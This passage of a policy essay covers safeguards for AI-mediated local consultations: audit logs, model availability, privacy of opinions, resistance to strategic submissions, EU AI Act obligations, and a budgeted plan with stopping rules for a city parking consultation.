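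Because drafts vary randomly, a dishonest operator could also rerun the mediator in secret until a draft omits the trial. If each draft has a one-in-ten chance of omitting it, seven runs give a 52% chance of at least one such draft, and 22 runs give a 90% chance. A fingerprint wouldn't reveal this, because every draft comes from the approved prompt. The convenor should fix the number of runs in advance and get the vendor's own record of requests, which would show any extra ones.

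### Keeping old models available

Outsiders can rerun a prompt only while the model is available. Shortly after Tsirtsis and colleagues submitted their paper, LinkedIn withdrew its AI tool for improving posts, which had been in use for more than two years, so outsiders can no longer test it. Logging the model as "the latest version" also makes reruns unreliable, because the vendor can change which model that name refers to.

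The contract should require the vendor to keep the exact model version available until the council has acted on the result and the time for complaints has passed, perhaps a year in total. If the vendor can't promise this, an auditor can generate a few hundred drafts with the model before the vendor withdraws it and store them with the log.

A model with downloadable files avoids this dependence. The Habermas Machine's drafting model has 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it requires specialised hardware, which an auditor can rent for a few hours.

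### Checking a log of private opinions

A complete log can expose people even more than a minority report can, because it contains every opinion in full. Even a predicted ranking can reveal that a particular resident wants to keep the voting age at 18. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may be more open with an AI mediator because nobody needs to know which view is theirs, and publishing everything would remove that advantage. They list protecting sensitive opinions among the problems designers still have to solve.

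The convenor can give different people different access.

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Prompts, model version, settings, times, vote totals, and drafts and edits after a privacy check |
| Each participant | Also their own submission, the predictions about them, and where their points ended up |
| The auditor | Everything |

Discarded drafts need a privacy check before publication because they may repeat details from residents' submissions. Asking residents for permission to publish their opinions is fair, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the published opinions may not represent all those submitted.

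The auditor should choose which records to inspect, and should inspect them on the convenor's computers without taking copies. The convenor may ask the auditor to remove identifying details from the report, but shouldn't be able to change its findings. Participants could choose the auditor by striking names from a list, as they might choose the mediator.

Weinberg writes that public bodies routinely waive their rights to audit algorithms or exercise them poorly, and that contracts contain accountability terms nobody can enforce in practice. He recommends making a real audit a condition of renewing the contract. A council that needs the system only once could instead hold back part of the payment until the auditor confirms that the log is complete. Weinberg also notes that there is no international standard for certifying these tools, so the convenor has to specify what the auditor will check.

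Researchers can still do useful work without access to the logs. Anyone with the prompt and the model can test them on invented opinions, which raise no privacy concerns. The audit of X's feature needed only public posts.

### Writing to suit the scoring model

Publication can also help participants manipulate the mediator. If a campaign group has a copy of the model that predicts rankings, it can test hundreds of wordings of the same opinion and submit the one that most lowers the predicted ranking of a draft it dislikes. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine relies on people stating their views sincerely, and they call for more research on detecting insincere submissions and on rules that reward honesty.

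How much exaggeration achieves depends on the voting rule. Suppose the mediator predicts how six residents would rate two drafts on a seven-point scale.

| | Trial in local elections | Civics lessons only |
|---|---|---|
| Four residents | 5 | 4 |
| Two residents, writing calmly | 4 | 5 |
| The same two, writing furiously | 1 | 7 |

If the mediator averages the ratings, the trial wins 4.7 to 4.3 when everyone writes calmly, but the lessons win 5.0 to 3.7 when the two residents exaggerate. If the mediator uses rankings instead, the trial wins four to two in both cases. With three or more drafts, people can sometimes gain under a ranking rule too, by making a strong rival draft look like their last choice.

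Keeping the scoring model secret is an imperfect defence against manipulation. Tessler and colleagues note that some people may learn how to influence the result just by using the system repeatedly. Secrecy would then favour experienced campaigners and people with contacts at the vendor over ordinary residents, who would not know how the scoring works.

A convenor running a single session can publish the fingerprint before it and the scoring model after it. In a series, publishing the scoring model after the first session would help people manipulate the second, so the auditor should have access throughout and the public should get the model at the end. The auditor can also measure the risk of manipulation by rewriting one resident's opinion in 20 different tones, keeping the substance sincere, and counting how often the winning draft changes.

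### Logs that few people read

Most residents will never open the log. The process for 1,000 people, which combines 111 statements in stages, would produce 1,776 drafts at 16 per statement, or more than 220,000 words before any revisions.

But only one person has to find a problem. X's prompt was public, and a single research team traced the lean to one sentence in it. Software can recalculate all 111 selections in minutes and flag any that don't match the log. An operator who knows somebody might check also has a reason to behave, though a weaker one if years pass and nobody does. The convenor should therefore pay for at least one check instead of relying on volunteers.

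Weinberg argues that transparency should serve participants as well as technical auditors, by showing people how the system categorised and weighted what they wrote. A convenor that sends residents the draft alongside their own submission could add a note listing the topic the mediator assigned to the submission and the sentence in the final statement that reflects it. Many people would read this note even if they would never read a log. If no sentence reflects the submission, the convenor should say so in the note.

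### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require the organiser of an ordinary consultation to publish prompts, model versions or logs. Its strictest relevant rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include those intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of such systems will have to manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

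The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set two conditions for this category. The provider must intend the system to influence voters' choices or turnout, and people must be directly exposed to its output. A system can meet both without changing any votes. Local elections and referendums count, but the draft doesn't mention public consultations. It excludes systems that only collect, analyse and present information objectively.

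A mediator that helps residents write a recommendation to their council therefore seems to fall outside the category. If the consultation leads to a referendum, a mediator that recommends a vote for or against would probably fall inside it, while one that writes a neutral summary for voters would probably stay outside. A slanted summary is harder to classify, because the test is what the provider intended. In *Intentionality Unlocked*, the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the draft's detailed examples but recalls its earlier complaint that requiring intent makes it very hard to classify any system as high-risk. It expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

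The Act also treats some systems for settling disputes as high-risk. Under the draft, these include AI systems that help an arbitrator apply the law to a case if the decision binds the parties, but not systems that help people reach a voluntary agreement.

Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new start date for this category as 2 December 2027.

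The transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The only extension is for marking the output of systems that were already on the market (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*).

| Duty | In force since | Does it cover a consultation? |
|---|---|---|
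| Tell people they are interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, if residents deal with the mediator directly |
| Mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes, but the duty falls on the system's provider |
| Disclose AI-generated text published to inform people on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | Probably, with an exception for reviewed text |
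| Meet the high-risk requirements | Not until 2 December 2027 | Generally not |

Under the exception in the third row, a convenor doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote a text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A council that follows good practice on human review could therefore publish an AI-written consensus statement without a label. It should add one anyway, since residents may want to know that AI wrote the statement.

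Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slants like those they measured are still legal in the EU. Companies that make general-purpose models must document how they tested them, but it is unclear whether this must include tests for slant. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. That includes X, but town consultation websites have far too few users to qualify. Convenors who want outsiders to be able to check a mediator will have to write publication and audit rights into their own rules and contracts.

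## Fitting the safeguards together within a budget

A city with a small staff can't run every safeguard in full, and some safeguards interfere with each other. Suppose a city asks 240 residents about street space and parking in one neighbourhood. It plans to use AI mediation over two evenings of two and a half hours each, with three staff who have 200 working hours in total. All figures for this city are illustrative.

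Consultations on this subject can go wrong without any AI. Lambeth Council in London asked residents of West Dulwich about parking controls and a low-traffic neighbourhood, which keeps through traffic out of residential streets. One question asked on which days the controls should operate if the council introduced them, so people who wanted no controls had to say so elsewhere. The council also held a drop-in session at a library, where there was strong feeling against the plans. It reported only that the session had let people look at the proposals and ask questions. Smith (2025), a deputy High Court judge, accepted that this account contained nothing inaccurate but called it "a masterclass in selective partial reporting".

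### The process from start to finish

1. The city publishes an open question: "What, if anything, should change about street space and parking here?" Staff test four mediators for slant and publish the results.
2. Residents name issues online. The city closes the list, then publishes how it will divide the issues and in what order residents will vote on them.
3. Residents approve the division and strike two of the four mediators.
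4. Each resident answers a short survey with rotated wordings and writes up to 100 words of opinion. The two remaining mediators each write two drafts, and human reviewers check them.
5. On the first evening, residents read the four drafts, discuss them at tables of six and write objections.
6. Over the next two weeks, the mediators revise their drafts, the reviewers check them again, and a panel of residents hears appeals.
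7. On the second evening, residents rank the revised drafts, which appear in rotated order. They vote on the winner's proposals issue by issue, then on the whole package against no change.
8. Dissenters write their minority report, staff publish the prompts and log, and the council replies.

The city's traffic staff should answer factual questions in writing, where everyone can read the answers. Snohomish County, Washington, kept its staff out of a 2026 civic assembly on government use of AI because it wanted to protect the assembly's independence. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), several participants questioned why they couldn't hear from the people they were writing policy for.

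Two evenings is very little time. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends at least four full days of deliberation. The Snohomish assembly took roughly 40 hours, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County is Showing us What Civics Looks Like*, so its 29 members spent about 1,160 hours in total. The city's 240 residents would spend a similar total, 1,200 hours, over the two evenings, but only five hours each.

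### Counting the cost

One minute of everybody's time costs four participant hours. At 200 words a minute, every 100 words that all 240 residents read costs two.

Showing four drafts instead of one adds three 150-word drafts in each of two rounds, or 900 words. Reading them takes each resident four and a half minutes, or 18 hours across all residents, not counting the time to compare the drafts.

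| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it leaves open | Participant hours | Staff hours | Cost to coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for slant | Using a mediator that favours one side | Omitting an option | 0 | 16 | None |
| Choosing the mediator | The city picks the one that suits it | A list whose members all lean the same way | 20 | 6 | None |
| Residents' list of issues | Keeping an awkward issue off the agenda | A loaded opening question | 40 | 20 | Items overlap or conflict |
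| Fixed issues and order | Rearranging votes after seeing opinions | A lopsided division from the start | 8 | 6 | Excludes some sensible packages |
| Rotated order and wording | Giving one option the best position or wording | An unbalanced set of wordings | 4 | 10 | People respond to different texts |
| Second mediator | A single drafter limits the choice | Gaps that both mediators share | 18 | 12 | More drafts to reconcile |
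| Human review | Invented, missing or loaded claims | Reviewers' own preferences | 22 | 20 | Edits may not fit together |
| Minority reports | Hiding disagreement | Silence about very small groups | 13 | 4 | A less decisive result |
| Published prompts and logs | Secret changes and reruns | Steering that nobody looks for | 4 | 16 | None |
| Total | | | 129 | 110 | |

The other participant figures are calculated the same way. For example, each participant spends three minutes checking how the drafts represent their view, which adds up to 12 hours across all participants. Five panel members also spend two hours each on appeals, bringing the total for human review to 22 hours.

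The estimate of staff time for review is less certain. Two people reading 240 submissions at the average speed in the Department for Transport's evaluation need about 13 hours, plus seven more hours to check drafts and settle disagreements. At the slowest speed in that evaluation, the total would be 31 hours instead of 20.

All nine safeguards together take about 32 minutes per resident. KNKX reports that Snohomish paid each participant $500, or about $12.50 an hour. At that rate, the 129 hours of residents' time would cost about $1,600, and 110 staff hours at $50 would add $5,500, not counting vendor or auditor fees. This is little compared with the $150,000 that Fort Collins budgeted for an assembly and the $450,000 that one cost in Petaluma, California, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*.

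Staff time is the tighter limit. If recruitment, the two evenings and the council's reply take 100 of the 200 staff hours, the remaining 100 aren't enough for the full set of safeguards. A larger group wouldn't change this much, because testing four mediators takes as long for 2,400 residents as for 240, although the reading time would grow tenfold.

### Where safeguards clash

Rotating the wording leaves a group with no single text to vote on together, so the city should do it only in the online survey, which residents answer alone. Everyone should still get the same fact sheet, since Weinberg warns that people given different background material may work from different facts.

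Late additions disrupt an agenda order fixed in advance. Suppose residents are due to vote on a cycle lane, then parking spaces, then permits, and on the second evening some shopkeepers propose delivery bays. If the city holds the vote on the bays before the vote on parking, the bays use up kerb space and may change how people vote on parking.

Snohomish faced a similar problem when a few participants wrote environmental recommendations in their own time because they felt the facilitators had kept the subject off the agenda. The facilitators eventually agreed to print the recommendations as a separate appendix. The city could make this a rule, so that a late proposal with 24 signatures (10% of residents) gets a vote after the planned votes if it is compatible with their results, and otherwise goes to the council in an appendix.

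Reviewers' edits can override the group's choice of draft. If residents choose a draft that would remove "some" parking spaces and a reviewer then changes "some" to "up to 20", the residents haven't approved the new text. Reviewers should make all changes except spelling corrections before the final ballot. Any other change after the ballot should go back to the residents, who choose between the two versions. At two minutes per resident, this second vote takes eight participant hours.

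Publishing full logs can reveal who dissented. At a table of six, the exact time of a vote may show who cast it, even if people vote anonymously on their phones, as they did in Snohomish. The city should leave those times out of the published log. Where openness and privacy still conflict, privacy should come first, because the auditor sees the full log either way and a published vote can't be made secret again.

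### Which safeguards need each other

A second mediator is worth its 18 participant hours and 12 staff hours only if tests show that the two mediators have different slants. The city should therefore run the tests before adding a second mediator. If it has to save time, it should drop the second mediator before it drops the tests.

Human review needs a log, because otherwise nobody can tell a correction from a change of substance. Staff have to keep it as they work. Smith explained that courts are cautious about reasons officials supply after a decision, since those reasons can't have influenced it. Lambeth's officers had at least noted visitors' comments at the library, and their brief notes conveyed the strength of opposition that the report left out.

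The sequence also matters for other safeguards. Residents need test results before they can sensibly strike mediators, and the city has to close the list of issues before it can fix the order of votes.

### Three packages

The more a city promises the public, the more it should spend on safeguards. IAP2 (2022), an international association for public participation, publishes a spectrum that pairs each level of public involvement with a promise. At the highest level, the promise is "We will implement what you decide." At the "consult" level, the organiser promises to listen and to explain how public input influenced the decision. A city that runs an advisory survey and promises only to publish the results is promising less than the "consult" level requires.

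| Package | Safeguards | Participant hours | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory survey | Slant test, rotation, published prompts and logs, and a quick check of 60 submissions | 8 | 45 |
| Consultation with a promised reply | As above, with full human review instead of the quick check, plus residents' list of issues and minority reports | 83 | 86 |
| Binding decision | All nine, plus a ballot text written by residents | 139 | 110 |

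The main danger in an advisory survey is a slanted summary, because there is no joint text to dissent from and no sequence of votes to rearrange. The city therefore tests the mediator, has a person check its work and lets outsiders check it too.

A promised reply gives people a reason to put effort into their answers, and the city has to show that it considered those answers. In England, courts apply four tests to a public body's consultation, even if the body didn't have to consult. The body must consult while its plans can still change, give enough reasons for its proposals that people can respond to them, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the responses. Residents' own list of issues helps meet the first test, and full review and minority reports help meet the last.

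The West Dulwich residents won their case, although proving a consultation unlawful is hard because something must have gone "clearly and radically wrong" with the process as a whole. The BBC's *Low-traffic neighbourhood unlawful* reports that the judge found the council had wrongly failed to consider their 53-page dossier. The court later ordered the scheme's immediate removal, according to the BBC's *Lambeth LTN to be removed immediately, court rules*. A mediator that accepts only 100 words per person cannot accept such a dossier, so the city also needs somebody to read long documents and record how they affected the result.

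A binding decision needs the remaining safeguards because the council can no longer notice a mistake and decide differently. The choice of mediator, the order of votes and the range of drafts then affect the outcome directly. Enríquez and colleagues argue that language models should stay at arm's length from formal democratic decisions. The city can follow this advice by having five residents, chosen by lot, write the ballot text from the mediators' drafts. At two hours each, they add ten hours to the 129.

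The city should also set the winning threshold before anyone votes. In Snohomish, recommendations needed 80% to pass, and one against using AI to replace whole departments or classes of jobs got 79%. If all 29 members voted, it would have passed with one more vote.

This city should choose the consultation with a promised reply. The city doesn't have the staff hours for the binding package, and five hours per resident is too little time for a decision that nobody can correct afterwards.

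### When to stop or revert to human drafting

The city should write its stopping rules before it sees any drafts. Otherwise, officials who dislike a draft can find a reason to stop. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a similar precaution in AI-assisted research, where people make their checks before they can see the results.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, or somebody edits the prompt | Pause and repeat the slant test |
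| Reviewers find that the mediator misread 12 of the 240 submissions (5%) | Pause, correct the errors and check every draft again |
| They find 36 misread submissions (15%) | Revert to human drafting |
| The mediator finds fewer than three-quarters of the themes that reviewers listed before seeing its work | People write the list of themes |
| A summary contradicts the vote counts | Withhold it until a person has corrected it |
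| The log has a gap or shows more drafts than the rules allow | Discard the drafts and revert to human drafting |
| A draft reveals who holds a view | Withdraw it at once |
| More than a third of residents choose "no joint statement" in the first round | Stop seeking one and report each position with its numbers |

The Department for Transport's experience supports the rule on model changes. Its tool's results were sensitive to minor changes in the prompts, and staff had to rework the prompts and test again whenever they upgraded the model. Without human help, the tool found about 75% of the themes that people had identified, so a mediator that does worse needs closer attention.

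The two error rates come from Snohomish, where one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others preferred a limit closer to 5%. Pausing the mediator at 5% and switching to human drafting at 15% avoids abandoning the mediator over a few mistakes.

Lambeth's survey shows why someone should check summaries against the numbers. Of those who answered a question about the proposals, 67.5% were unhappy or very unhappy, but an official assessment said that only a minority didn't support some part of the scheme.

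A facilitator and a member of the residents' appeals panel should each be able to pause the process, but city officials shouldn't. A 15-minute pause during an evening uses 60 participant hours, more than any single safeguard in the table, so reviewers should do most of these checks before residents arrive.

Human drafting also needs a budget. If the city reserves eight staff hours for two facilitators to write a statement from the reviewers' notes, the consultation package takes 94 of the 100 available hours, and slow reviewers could use up the other six. If the mediator fails on the second evening, there won't be time to write a new statement. Residents should then vote on the proposals the reviewers have already approved, and the facilitators can write the statement that week and send it to everyone for online approval.
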